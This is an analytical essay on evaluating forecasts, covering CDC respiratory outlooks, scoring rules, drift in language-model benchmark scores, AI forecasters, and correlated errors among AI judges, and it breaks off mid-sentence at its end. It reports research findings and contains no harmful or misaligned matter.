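CDC publishes an outlook each August for the coming respiratory season. CDC's *2024-2025 Respiratory Disease Season Outlook Evaluation* reports that experts had given a 54% chance that the combined peak of COVID-19, flu and RSV hospitalizations would be within 20% of the previous season's. The peak fell within that range, at 19.3 per 100,000 people compared with 21 the season before. But the experts had also expected a flu peak similar to or lower than the previous one, and flu had its first high-severity season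 since 2017–18. The combined peak stayed within the range because COVID-19 and RSV peaked lower than the year before.

The outlook had two COVID-19 scenarios, which used different data to estimate the size of the preceding summer wave. Scenario A projected a peak of 7.2 to 9.7 weekly hospitalizations per 100,000, and Scenario B projected 4.2 to 5.8. One surveillance system recorded a peak of 4.2 and another recorded 5.5, both within Scenario B's range.

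That agreement is weaker evidence for the model than it looks. CDC had assumed that a variant able to evade much of people's immunity would emerge by November, and none did. In a December update, its modeling suggested that without such a variant there would be no substantial winter wave, or one much smaller than the summer's. If the model had correctly assumed no such variant, Scenario B's peak might have been too low. The winter wave was smaller than the summer one, as the update had projected, but CDC also had several more months of data by then.

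For the following season, CDC's *2025-2026 Respiratory Disease Season Outlook Evaluation* found that the COVID-19 scenarios got the timing of the peak about right but overestimated its size. CDC lists several possible reasons, including immunity from a large summer wave, milder infections, less testing and the absence of a new variant. The absence of a new variant can't explain an overestimate in the scenario that assumed there wouldn't be one. The other explanations could all be true at once, and hospitalization figures alone aren't enough to tell them apart.

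### When an honest forecast gets a worse score

Proper scoring rules reward honesty only if the forecast doesn't affect the outcome. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) shows that when the forecast does affect the outcome, the report with the best expected score is generally not honest.

Suppose a forecast of rising case counts leads more people to get tested, so the chance of a rise is 20% plus half the announced probability. The honest forecast is 40%, because announcing it makes the chance 40%. Its expected Brier score is 0.24 (lower is better). Announcing 0% reduces the chance to 20% and gives an expected score of 0.20. The false forecast scores better because it makes the outcome easier to predict.

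Conditional forecasts can have a similar problem if officials use them to choose a policy. Suppose a forecaster believes that a surge has a 50% chance of happening if schools close and a 90% chance if they stay open. An honest report leads officials to close the schools, and the forecaster's expected Brier score is 0.25. If the forecaster instead reports a 95% chance for closing and 90% for staying open, officials keep the schools open, so the false claim about closing is never tested and the expected score improves to 0.09. Boeken and colleagues prove that the usual proper scoring rules can't generally prevent this.

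One remedy is for officials to choose a policy at random, giving every option some chance, and to weight scores more heavily when the chosen policy was unlikely. Chen, Kash and colleagues, in *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making*, analyze rules that make honesty the best strategy for experts who advise on decisions. Randomizing might be acceptable for deciding which districts get a vaccination campaign first, but hardly for deciding whether to impose a national lockdown.

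### Predictions that nobody can score

Record and Pershing note that the US and UK took major action after Imperial College's early projections that millions would die of COVID-19 without social distancing. Once people began distancing, evaluators could no longer check those projections against the death toll. They could rerun the model under the measures countries adopted, but its figure for doing nothing would remain untested unless a comparable country had done nothing.

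The same is true of any scenario far outside what has happened anywhere. Other conditions may well have occurred but left no usable record. Howerton and colleagues couldn't check the scenario hub's assumptions about distancing and similar measures because they found no matching data on compliance. They also had no valid scenario for the weeks after an unforeseen variant took over. They could still compare the projections for those weeks with the outcome, but the result wouldn't show how good the models were under the assumed conditions.

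Stating assumptions removes the feedback only if they cover every way the projection could change the outcome. A scenario might specify official policy but leave out voluntary caution. If an alarming projection keeps people at home, cases will fall short of it even though officials did what the scenario assumed. Modelers can try to include such reactions, but *Epidemic Forecasting and Behavioral Response Estimation with a Behavior-Coupled SEIR Model* (2026) notes that different accounts of behavior can fit the same data about equally well and still imply different epidemics. Measuring the effect of publication would require comparable places where people never saw the projection, and no such places exist when a national forecast is on a public website.

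## Experiments on AI systems whose data change

People also use benchmark scores as forecasts. If a hospital picks a language model because it answered 80% of a set of medical questions correctly, the hospital is assuming that the model will answer about 80% of next year's questions correctly too. Thomas, Block and Goldblum (2026) tested that assumption in *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem*. They kept 19 models fixed, ran them on dated material from many years, and measured how well scores on older material predicted scores on newer material.

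### How test scores go stale

The models came from four open-weight families (Qwen3, Gemma 3, OLMo 2 and Llama 3.1). Six Qwen3 models count twice because the researchers ran them with and without a reasoning step. The 12 datasets each contain about 4,000 to 2 million examples, dated from 1999 to 2025. The tasks include classifying patents, matching court rulings to the precedents they cite, rating software vulnerabilities and answering questions about the news.

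Thomas and colleagues calculated each model's score for every year and, in ten of the datasets, for every month. They used an older score as a prediction of a later one. The error grew steadily with the age of the score, and the largest errors grew fastest. As scores went from one month old to 48 months old, the 90th percentile of the error rose by 2.5 percentage points.

Newer material wasn't always harder. The researchers separately tested two OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Luna. Both did worse on recent papers in a citation task but better on recent articles in a news task. A score from older material can therefore be too low or too high as an estimate of performance on newer material.

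The speed of ageing also depends on the subject. In a side experiment, the researchers used past test results to choose between two ways of selecting training data. Using the latest yearly results, they picked the better option for the following year 97% of the time. Using results five years old, they were right only 51% of the time for general web text, which is about chance, but for medical and scientific papers old results worked about as well as new ones.

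One reason is that text itself changes. Thomas and colleagues trained small language models on web text from a single year and tested them on other years. The models did worse as the gap between the years widened, especially when the test text was newer than the training text. Some of the change in the text came from how it was collected, much as changes in testing alter case counts. The sharpest shift in topics came in 2017, when Common Crawl, the web archive behind all three of the study's text collections, began covering a wider range of sites.

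Most of the test years in the main experiment come before the models existed. Predicting Llama 3.1's score for 2015 from its score for 2014, for example, compares two sets of questions written long before its release in 2024. Some of the answers are also newer than the questions. For patents, the researchers used current classifications, which may differ from those examiners originally assigned. The results are good evidence that performance varies with the date of the material, but weaker evidence about how a deployed model's performance changes after training ends.

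LiveCodeBench, a benchmark that keeps adding dated programming problems, comes closer to testing that. Its public leaderboard covers 28 models on 1,055 problems from May 2023 to April 2025. With related models grouped into 20 families, scores from the previous month differed from a given month's scores by 8.2 points on average, and scores from a year earlier differed by 18.7. Models may have seen the older problems in training, which would inflate their early scores. But when Thomas and colleagues used only problems released after each model's training cutoff, recent scores still predicted much better than the average of all past scores. However, the comparison between newer and older scores covers only 12 target months, and the 28 models' results within a month aren't independent, because a hard month is hard for all of them.

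### Predicting the next score

Developers usually report one score for a whole benchmark, regardless of when its questions were dated. Thomas and colleagues used the average of all past scores to represent this practice and compared it with several forecasts. The table gives mean absolute errors in percentage points.

| Forecast of the next score | 12 datasets, yearly | 10 datasets, monthly | LiveCodeBench, monthly |
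|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all past scores | 3.08 | 2.16 | 15.49 |
| Linear trend | 2.76 | 1.53 | 8.54 |
| Exponential smoothing | 2.09 | 1.37 | 9.07 |
| Persistence | 2.00 | 1.74 | 8.51 |
| Chronos-2 | 1.94 | 1.34 | 8.84 |

Persistence, which repeats the latest score as its forecast, cut the error by 35% for yearly scores, 20% for monthly scores and 45% on LiveCodeBench. Exponential smoothing and Chronos-2 both clearly beat persistence on the monthly scores from the ten datasets, but not on LiveCodeBench. Exponential smoothing averages past scores, giving older ones less weight, and Chronos-2 is a neural network pretrained on many kinds of time series.

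Sampling noise probably explains much of the monthly difference. The legal dataset has 10,000 examples a year, so a model that gets 80% of them right has a standard error of about 0.4 points on a yearly score and 1.4 points on a monthly one. Persistence carries all of last month's noise into its prediction, while smoothing averages some of it away.

The average of all past scores is an easy forecast to beat when scores have drifted for a decade. An evaluator who already uses only last year's questions would gain little from a more complex method, since Chronos-2 improved on persistence by 3% at the yearly scale. The absolute gain is also modest on the 12 datasets, at about one percentage point, but it is seven points on LiveCodeBench.

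### Choosing a model

Old scores can also lead a buyer to the wrong model. In a task that asks for an arXiv paper's subject category from its title, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct had the highest average past score in each of 11 target years, but Qwen3-32B with reasoning performed best in ten of them. Qwen had overtaken Llama partway through the series, but the average still included the earlier years. This was the worst case in the study. Across all the datasets, yearly forecasts that accounted for time roughly halved how often a buyer would choose a model more than two points worse than the best one.

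With monthly scores, persistence gave better predictions than the average of all past scores but was worse for choosing models. The following example shows how that can happen.

| | Model A | Model B | Model chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all past months | 62 | 60 | A |
| Last month | 50 | 51 | B |
| This month's actual score | 52 | 50 | A was better |

The questions have become harder, so the long-run average overestimates both models' scores by 10 points. Persistence, which reuses last month's scores, is off by only 2 points for A and 1 for B. But B happened to score higher last month, so persistence ranks the models in the wrong order, while the long-run average ranks them correctly.

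Thomas and colleagues separated the two effects by splitting each model's error into a part shared by all 19 models and a part of its own:

model's error = average error of all models + remainder

The part of the error that all models share can't change their order. In the example, the long-run average has a shared error of 10 points and no remainder. Persistence has almost no shared error, but it has a remainder of 1.5 points for each model, in opposite directions. In the real monthly data, removing the shared part shrank persistence's advantage from 19.8% to 3.3%. Chronos-2 kept an advantage of 23.3% and chose models better.

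The split doesn't fully explain why persistence led to worse choices than the average, since persistence still had a small advantage in the part that affects rankings. Noise at the top of the table may explain the rest. A buyer who takes the highest of several noisy monthly scores will often pick a model that had a lucky month. Yearly scores are much less noisy, and persistence improved the choice of model when those were used.

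### New phones and new people in two mines

Devices and users change too. In *Accountable and uncertainty-aware evaluation of sensor-based AI under distribution shift*, Platte, Thomanek and colleagues (2026) trained models to recognize locations in two underground mines, where GPS doesn't work. The models used small local distortions of the Earth's magnetic field, which the researchers recorded by walking through the tunnels with smartphones.

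Each input was a window of several seconds, and neighboring windows overlapped, so splitting the recordings at random put nearly identical stretches of the same walk into both training and test data. On a scale from 0 to 1, the random split overstated performance by 0.14 compared with a test on a phone absent from training, and by 0.41 compared with a test on a person absent from training. Both gaps were measured on the original recordings, so they were not caused by the models aging.

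Platte and colleagues found that the random split's ranking of different ways to represent the sensor data did not predict their ranking under the harder tests. The random split overstated some designs' performance more than others', so the design that ranked first on it was not necessarily the best. Giving the models extra information about the phone's orientation made them worse once conditions changed.

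The team returned to one of the mines 34 months later and tested the unchanged models. A person whose walks they had kept out of training carried a phone that went on sale after the first recordings. Only 42 of the 95 original location classes were still accessible. The physical markers were gone, so the researchers reconstructed their positions from plans and landmarks, and some apparent errors may only reflect boundaries that had moved.

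The researchers summarized the result by its 5% quantile across 299 repeated training runs, the level that 95% of the runs exceeded. For precision on the locations still accessible, this quantile was 0.39, or 16.5 times chance. The average can be misleading here because a company usually deploys one trained model. In one configuration, some runs worked and others failed almost completely. The average across runs easily passed the researchers' test, but the 5% quantile was less than a tenth of the chance level.

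### Language models and fast-growing series

When an AI system is the forecaster, the shift happens in the series it predicts. Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026) found in *Is Capability a Liability?* that more capable language models gave worse long-range forecasts of series that grow faster and faster and may then change direction. They tested 29 models from seven developers, ranging from GPT-3.5 Turbo to Claude Opus 4.6, and ranked them by a combined index of standard benchmark scores. Developers have since released stronger models, and the study can't show whether those make the same error.

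The clearest experiment used 50 simulated epidemics. Models received 60 days of rising infections as unlabeled numbers and forecast up to 210 days ahead, by which time an intervention had brought infections down. The rank correlation between capability and accuracy was −0.62, where −1 would mean that a more capable model always did worse. The correlation was +0.61 when linear growth came before the same kind of drop, so the drop alone didn't cause the negative correlation.

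The pattern also appeared in 1,339 measles seasons in US states and territories between 1928 and 1962, which the researchers hadn't selected for dramatic reversals. The correlation was +0.64 two weeks ahead, reached zero by about eight weeks and was −0.41 at 20 weeks. For flu, it was slightly above zero. CDC's hubs forecast only a few weeks ahead, so these results give little reason to exclude language models from the hubs. The results are more worrying for anyone who wants an outlook for a whole season.

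The forecasts got worse in the upper tail. The models gave five quantiles for each forecast, and the more capable ones raised the 90% quantile to follow the growth, while the 10% quantile stayed about as accurate as before. The penalty for the 90% quantile is 0.9 points for each case by which the outcome exceeds it and 0.1 points for each case by which the outcome falls short. A quantile of 200 with an outcome of 300 therefore gets the same 90-point penalty as a quantile of 1,000 with an outcome of 100. Overshooting adds little to the penalty unless the overshoot is very large, but exponential growth makes very large overshoots easy.

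Merrill and colleagues suggest that a high upper quantile helps in the few severe cases but hurts more in the many ordinary ones. Their measles results don't fit this well. At 16 weeks, on average only 21% of outcomes fell below the models' 90% quantiles, so the forecasts were usually too low, and the more capable models had better coverage. A minority of extreme overestimates probably caused the poor averages. Three models had mean errors above 100,000 cases, compared with about 400 for some of the best. Such errors would count for much less on a log scale, and the ranking might change.

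Telling the models what they were forecasting had mixed effects. For COVID-19, naming the country and start date turned the correlation positive, but the models' training data may have included what happened next. For hyperinflation, this kind of context made no difference, even though the models could usually identify the crisis when asked. In one forecast for Brazil, Claude Opus 4.6's response mentioned that a currency reform might stabilize prices, but its median forecast was about seven million times too high.

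A yes/no score can hide this failure. If a model gives a 90% chance that cases will exceed 1,000, its Brier score is the same whether its upper quantile is 5,000 or 5 million. Merrill and colleagues found a correlation of +0.45 between capability and accuracy on yes/no questions about simulated strategy games. When they asked for the quantities themselves, the correlation was −0.42 at the longest horizon.

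### The ForecastBench standings

ForecastBench, the best-known live test of AI forecasters, has so far scored probabilities given for yes/no questions about future events. Some questions come from prediction markets, and others from templates applied to data such as share prices. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, from July 2026, ranked a system from Cassi AI first among AI entries. That system and entries from xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records. Cassi's system also ranked above the superforecasters' median on market questions, a first for AI. On a preliminary leaderboard for the data questions alone, 17 entries ranked above the superforecasters.

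The comparison with people is indirect. The Forecasting Research Institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, and according to its earlier post, *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, the latest models did not answer any of the same questions as the original superforecasters. The ranking therefore depends on a statistical adjustment for question difficulty, which the institute says becomes less reliable over time. It planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

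The same earlier post had extrapolated past progress to predict parity in June 2026 on data questions and in August on market questions. AI systems reached parity about a month earlier on each, in May and July. The forecast was successful, but its 95% interval for overall parity ran from January 2026 to November 2027, which was wide enough to make a miss unlikely.

For market questions, the counterpart to the persistence baseline is to copy the current market price, which forecasters can see. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, checked 527 forecasters in August and found that none clearly beat the price after allowing for the number of tests. Cassi's system and the superforecaster median came closest. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* points out that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it was shown. Good Judgment has a commercial interest here because it sells superforecasters'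 predictions, but the objection is sound. A high score on these questions may show mainly that a system follows the market price.

Another live contest shows a similar gap between bots and people. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that ten professional forecasters from Metaculus beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a difference far from statistically significant. A year earlier, the gap was about 20 points. A team of all 274 bots trailed the professionals by 12 points, so adding weak forecasters did not help.

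ForecastBench's main score, the Brier Index, has a small flaw. *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret* (Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds) defines it as (1 − √Brier score) × 100%. For a single question, this equals the probability given to what happened, which is the linear score that rewards false certainty. After a reader pointed out the problem, the Forecasting Research Institute acknowledged it and said the ranking was unaffected. That is correct for finished results, because a lower average Brier score always gives a higher index.

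The institute also planned to add quantile questions in autumn 2026, which could reveal upper-tail errors like those Merrill and colleagues found. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) considers AI forecasters at least equal to top humans on traditional questions and lists conditional forecasts among the remaining challenges.

### EpiEvolve and the hub ensemble

An AI forecaster might adapt to a shift by learning from its own recent mistakes. *EpiEvolve* (Lu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that does this even though its language model was frozen after training on COVID-19 data up to May 2021. Each week until December 2022, the system predicted whether hospitalizations in each of the 50 states would fall substantially, fall moderately, stay stable, rise moderately or rise substantially.

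When outcomes arrive, EpiEvolve writes and stores a one-sentence lesson about each forecast. For a new forecast, it retrieves the eight most relevant past cases, giving half as much weight to those from before the latest detected shift. Every four weeks, it also turns recurring lessons into rules. One rule predicts a moderate rise if a new variant is emerging, at least two of the last five weeks were stable, and less than 75% of people are vaccinated.

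The table shows the percentage of correct predictions while each variant was dominant.

| Method | Delta and earlier | BA.1 | BA.2 | BA.5 | BQ.1 | All weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hub ensemble, converted to classes | 39.3 | 45.8 | 46.9 | 13.9 | 16.5 | 32.5 |
| Frozen model alone | 58.7 | 71.3 | 64.2 | 43.1 | 45.6 | 56.1 |
| Model with periodic retraining | 58.7 | 70.0 | 62.5 | 46.0 | 49.0 | 56.6 |
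| EpiEvolve | 62.4 | 75.1 | 68.7 | 56.3 | 58.2 | 62.9 |

EpiEvolve gained about 13 points over the frozen model in the BA.5 and BQ.1 periods, which were furthest from the training data. After a change of variant, it took an average of two weeks to reach its usual accuracy for the new period, compared with five for the frozen model. These comparisons are fairly informative because both systems used the same model and data. But the average covers only four changes of variant. EpiEvolve's default settings were also the best of those tried on these same weeks, so part of the gain may come from tuning.

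It isn't clear whether the test used the data that forecasters had at the time. Lu and colleagues require every input to predate its forecast, but they don't say which version of the hospital counts they used, so the counts may include later corrections. EpiEvolve also receives each week's true outcome before the next round, whereas a real system would have had to learn from provisional figures. The underlying model, Qwen3, came out in 2025, so its training text may well describe the Omicron waves. These advantages affect the comparison with the hub much more than the comparison with the frozen model, which shared most of them.

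The conversion of the hub's forecasts is a bigger problem. The ensemble gave 23 quantiles for the number of hospitalizations. Lu and colleagues assigned each quantile to one of the five classes and took the most common class as the ensemble's prediction. Suppose "stable" means a change of less than 1 per 100,000 people, "substantial" means a change of more than 3, and the ensemble's forecast is a bell curve centered on no change with a standard deviation of 4 per 100,000. Three quantiles then count as stable, four each as a moderate rise and a moderate fall, and six each as a substantial rise and a substantial fall. The ensemble's prediction is therefore a tie between a substantial rise and a substantial fall, although its forecast was centered on no change.

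Choosing the most likely class is a reasonable way to maximize accuracy, and in this example each extreme class is slightly more likely than "stable" (23% against 20%). But hub quantiles are closer together in the tails, so counting the quantiles in each class overstates the probability of the extremes. In addition, the hub's teams predicted numbers of patients, whereas Lu and colleagues trained their model to predict the five classes directly.

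The ensemble's results in the last two periods also look suspicious. The converted ensemble was right 14% and 17% of the time, while random guessing would be right 20% of the time. Repeatedly missing turning points could explain such low scores, but so could a mismatch in the conversion or the data. Over the whole test, always answering "stable" would have been right 29% of the time, not far below the ensemble's 32.5%. Lu and colleagues don't report a persistence baseline. Their results support using memory with a frozen model, but provide very little evidence on whether EpiEvolve forecasts better than the hub. A fairer test would have EpiEvolve produce quantiles and use WIS to score both its forecasts and the hub's.

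### Abrupt shifts and open-ended tasks

In these experiments, recent observations are a strong guide, as they were for flu. Rankings from old data can mislead in both AI and epidemic forecasting. Thomas and colleagues also found errors shared across AI models, similar to the shared errors of hub models that averaging can't remove.

The agreement mostly concerns gradual change. Thomas and colleagues averaged errors over many periods, which can hide a sudden failure. If a model's score drifts by one point in each of nine years and falls by 20 in the tenth, persistence has an average error of 2.9 points, which looks tolerable even though it failed to predict the fall. EpiEvolve's test and the simulated epidemics include abrupt changes, but only in numerical forecasting.

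Nearly all the tasks also have answers that a computer can check against a label, a number or a set of software tests. Much of what people now ask of AI systems can't be checked this way. If a model drafts a patient's discharge summary, someone has to judge whether it is good, and that person's standards may change along with the patients. Thomas and colleagues included a task that involved summarizing medical abstracts, but they scored only whether the model wrote exactly three bullet points with no more than 50 words in total.

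## Which hub practices transfer to AI evaluation

Most of what a flu hub does depends on a number that CDC publishes every Wednesday during the flu season and that none of the forecasting teams produce. A hub for AI systems would need a similar number, such as the share of an AI medical assistant's answers next month that pharmacists judge to be wrong. Some hub practices would work for forecasting such a number with little change, but others require conditions that AI deployments often don't meet.

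### Recorded predictions in a common format

Recording predictions before the outcome exists is probably the easiest practice to copy. It works for flu because hospitals report the outcome within weeks and have no stake in any team's score. A deployed AI system also produces new outcomes every week, but the company that sells it often counts the errors and has a stake in the result, so a hub would need someone else to count them.

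The target also has to stay measurable until the outcome is due. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reviews a survey in which 421 people made predictions for the end of 2025. One question was whether OpenAI would raise its rating of its models' persuasion risk from medium to high. OpenAI removed that category from its risk framework in April, so the question could not be resolved. The best reported score on OSWorld, a test of simple computer tasks, was also revised after the review came out, from 66.3% to 72.6%. The median forecast had been 60%, so the revision doubled its error from about 6 points to 13.

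A common format works for epidemics because hospitals count admissions under one definition. An AI model's score depends heavily on its harness, the software that presents the task to the model and stores its notes. ARC-AGI-3, a test run by the ARC Prize Foundation, puts a model into interactive environments without telling it the rules or the goal. *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with ARC Prize's harness and 99.9% with OpenAI's, and that ARC Prize revised five metrics after launch. If one team had predicted 65% for "Astra's score" and another 98%, both could have claimed success. A common format for AI therefore has to specify the harness, the tools and the number of attempts. It should probably also specify the budget, since the 62.7% run cost $26,000.

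### A fixed model or a fixed test

Persistence is a hard baseline to beat for flu because each week's admissions are usually close to the previous week's. Thomas and colleagues found that it also does fairly well when a fixed model is applied to new data. It can fail completely when the test stays fixed and developers keep releasing new models.

Frontier models scored below 1% on ARC-AGI-3 when ARC Prize launched it in March 2026, according to the launch paper, *ARC-AGI-3*. On 3 September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported a score of 62.7% for GPT-6 Astra. In November, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% with the standard harness, according to an ARC Prize figure that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026).

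A persistence forecast made in March would have been more than 60 points too low for September. A forecaster who responded by extending a straight line through the March and September scores would have predicted more than 80% for November and done worse than persistence, which was then less than 8 points off. The choice of harness mattered more than either method, because *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the November model scored 100% with a special setup.

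Trends in smoother measures can also change abruptly. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts unseen text before its developers train it further for particular uses. In November 2026, OpenAI published this figure for 13 of its models, all measured on the same held-out sample of its own code. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to the series. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. Extending the old line from February to November gives a fall of about 0.017, while the new line gives about 0.117. The new slope is based on very few points, and placing the break where it fits best tends to make the change look sharp. Still, a forecast interval based on the changes of earlier years would have been far too narrow.

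A hub that covers both fixed models and new models on a fixed test needs a different baseline for each. A persistence baseline, which carries the latest value forward, is fine for a fixed model. For new models, a baseline could start from the latest score and base its spread on the jumps in scores seen on earlier tests. Its intervals would be very wide, which seems right.

### Archives, scores and periods

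Hubs save each week's version of the data. An AI archive has to hold the model's answers, the exact version of the model and the grading method. Saved answers allowed Chen (2026) to correct a grading error in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* The grading program, which looked for the first letter of an answer, misjudged wordy models. Its accuracy figures were off by 26 points for Llama 4 Maverick and by 5 points for the average model. Chen could regrade all the saved answers without running any model again.

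Saving the model itself is harder. Chen recorded exact dated versions, but a hospital that uses an assistant through an online service may not have that option. The vendor can withdraw the old model and offer a new one under the same product name. The hospital could still regrade last month's answers, but it couldn't test last month's model on this month's questions.

Proper scores need an outcome that everyone accepts and that the forecast doesn't affect. A count of wrong answers under a written rubric comes reasonably close to meeting the first requirement, but broader questions about AI usually don't. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a panel of 339 experts who make falsifiable forecasts about AI every month. One question asks when artificial general intelligence will exist. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and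 Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the answer depends on whether more than half of the panelists agree that it exists. This rule gives a clear result, but it means the panelists are forecasting their own votes.

Labels can also be accurate and still measure the wrong thing. Mukundan and colleagues give the example of arrest records, which reflect policing as well as offending. They note that employers mostly see the job performance of people they hired, so the labels cover only selected cases. A hub that used customer complaints to count an AI assistant's errors would have both problems, since complaints depend partly on customers' patience and omit errors that customers don't notice.

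Reporting results by period works for COVID-19 because laboratories track which variant is dominant. For an AI system, a new period naturally begins with each software version or large change in who uses it. An evaluator can define these periods in advance only if the vendor announces its updates.

### Combining answers, verdicts and forecasts

Averaging teams' forecasts helps a hub less when the teams' errors are more correlated. In AI evaluation, people can combine several models' answers to one question, several evaluators' verdicts on one answer, or several teams' forecasts of a model's future error rate. Whether combining works in one of these cases is weak evidence about whether it works in the others.

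Choosing models from different vendors does not guarantee that their wrong answers will be independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) examined about 350 models and found that more accurate ones agreed more often when both were wrong. In a smaller set of 71 models, one from Google and one from the software company Writer gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although the companies have stated no connection between them.

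In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models got 84.3% of questions right, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one of the 15 had the right answer 98.4% of the time, but the models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. The comparison somewhat favors the single model, because the researchers picked it after seeing the scores, but that probably doesn't explain the whole six-point gap.

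Chen shows that if all the models fail on a share β of the questions, no method that selects one of their answers can get more than 1 − β right, whether it uses voting or sends each question to the most suitable model. On 330 competition math problems, all 67 models in the study failed on 17, or 5.2%, so the limit was 94.8%. A standard statistical model fitted to the correlations between pairs of models predicted that they would all fail on only about 2%. Average pairwise correlation, which researchers have also used to study the COVID-19 hub's models, can therefore understate how often all the models fail together. The size of the gap is uncertain because it depends on only 17 problems, and an error in the answer key would also look like all 67 models failing.

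Panels of AI judges, which grade other models' answers, have a similar weakness. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine judges from seven model families 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another. The reference answer was the majority view of 100 people. The judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.391, so the panel was worth only about as much as 2.2 independent judges. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, whereas nine independent judges of the same accuracy would almost never have been unanimously wrong. Some of these shared errors may be on questions that people also disagreed about, but Kohli found that difficulty explained only a small part of the shortfall.

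More capable judges can be even less independent. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on choosing the better of two responses. Each was right 91–93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56.

| Panel | Task | Effective votes | Majority vote | Best single judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli, 9 judges | Does one sentence follow from another? | 2.2 | 72.0% | 71.8% |
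| Same judges | Same task, different sentences | 2.4 | 77.7% | 84.2% |
| Same judges | Which explanation is likelier? | 2.5 | 88.7% | 91.2% |
| Hossain and colleagues, 3 judges | Which response is better? | 1.4 | 93.3% | About 93% |

More independence among judges doesn't always improve accuracy. When Hossain and colleagues added five weaker open-weight judges to a panel of six frontier ones, the number of effective votes rose from 1.9 to 3.8. The enlarged panel was right 91.5% of the time, behind the three judges in the table. On a second dataset, about response safety, the enlarged panel was the most accurate, at 71.3%.

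Correlated judges also make weak evidence look strong. If ten judges each compare two systems on the same 100 examples, they cast 1,000 votes on only 100 examples. In up to 28% of Hossain and colleagues' comparisons, the difference between the systems was statistically significant only when every vote was treated as independent.

It seems natural to pair judges from different model families. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, explain why this may not help much. If two judges accept a false claim with probabilities p₁ and p₂, and their errors have correlation r, the chance that both accept it is

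p₁p₂ + r · √[p₁(1 − p₁) · p₂(1 − p₂)]

Suppose two judges each accept 25% of false claims, and the correlation between their errors is 0.36. Then 13.0% of false claims pass both judges. Lowering the correlation to 0.26 reduces this to 11.1%, while keeping it at 0.36 but using judges that each accept 20% reduces it to 9.8%. In experiments with 15 open-weight models, pairing judges from different model families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another way of reading the models' internal activity, that share rose slightly.

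Gorbett and colleagues also describe a check that needs no labels. An evaluator asks both judges about a claim and its opposite, such as "61 is larger than 72" and "61 is smaller than 72". If both judges accept both claims, they share an error. But judges that consistently accept the false claim and reject the true one pass the check, so it gives only a minimum for the errors they share. Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of trusted labels to find shared mistakes, which means people still have to grade some cases.

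Combining forecasts of a model's future performance is the closest match to what epidemic hubs do. The nearest evidence on this practice comes from forecasting tournaments about AI progress.

### Tournaments on AI progress

The survey that Epoch AI reviews lets us compare a combined forecast with persistence. The table covers four tests scored in percent. Where OpenAI's o3 model raised the record around the time of the survey, the starting score includes o3's result, which helps persistence.

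| Test | Starting score | Median forecast | Outcome | Persistence error | Error of median forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (software bugs) | 71.7 | 88 | 80.9 | 9.2 | 7.1 |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35 | 62 | 82 | 47.0 | 20.0 |
| OSWorld (computer tasks) | 24.5 | 60 | 72.6 | 48.1 | 12.6 |
| FrontierMath (advanced math) | 24 | 40 | 40.7 | 16.7 | 0.7 |

The median forecast was off by 10 points on average, compared with 30 for persistence. This is encouraging, but persistence is a weak baseline when every score is rising, and a trend line would have been a fairer one. The four results also aren't independent, because the same new models raised all the scores. Most participants expected rapid progress, so they may just have been lucky that progress was rapid that year. However, those who expected human-level AI only after 2030 did about as well as the rest.

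The same forecasters did worse on revenue. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach a combined annualized $16 billion, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion. Epoch AI suggests that forecasters had less good data for extrapolating effects outside the laboratory. A hub for deployed systems would face the same shortage at first.

Forecasters of AI progress can also share errors. Experts and superforecasters both underestimated progress on three tests of math, general knowledge and reading, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. In spring 2026, the institute's monthly panel predicted the length of software task that the best AI model would complete 80% of the time by the end of the year, with length measured by how long an expert would need. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. The median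 forecast was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. On 8 May, before the survey closed, the record reached 3.1 hours. A record can't fall, so the public's median was already too low. An average of the three groups' forecasts would have been little better than any one of them.

All of these questions are about what new models can do. Skill at predicting benchmark records may not carry over to forecasting one assistant's error rate in one hospital.

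### A monthly hub for one assistant

Suppose a hospital uses an AI assistant to answer patients' questions about their medicines. At the end of each month, several teams submit quantiles for the share of next month's answers that will be wrong. When that month is over, a neutral party draws 400 of the month's answers at random. Two pharmacists judge each answer by a written rubric, and a third settles disagreements. The hub then uses WIS to score the forecasts and a persistence baseline.

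If the true error rate is 8%, the standard error of the measured rate is

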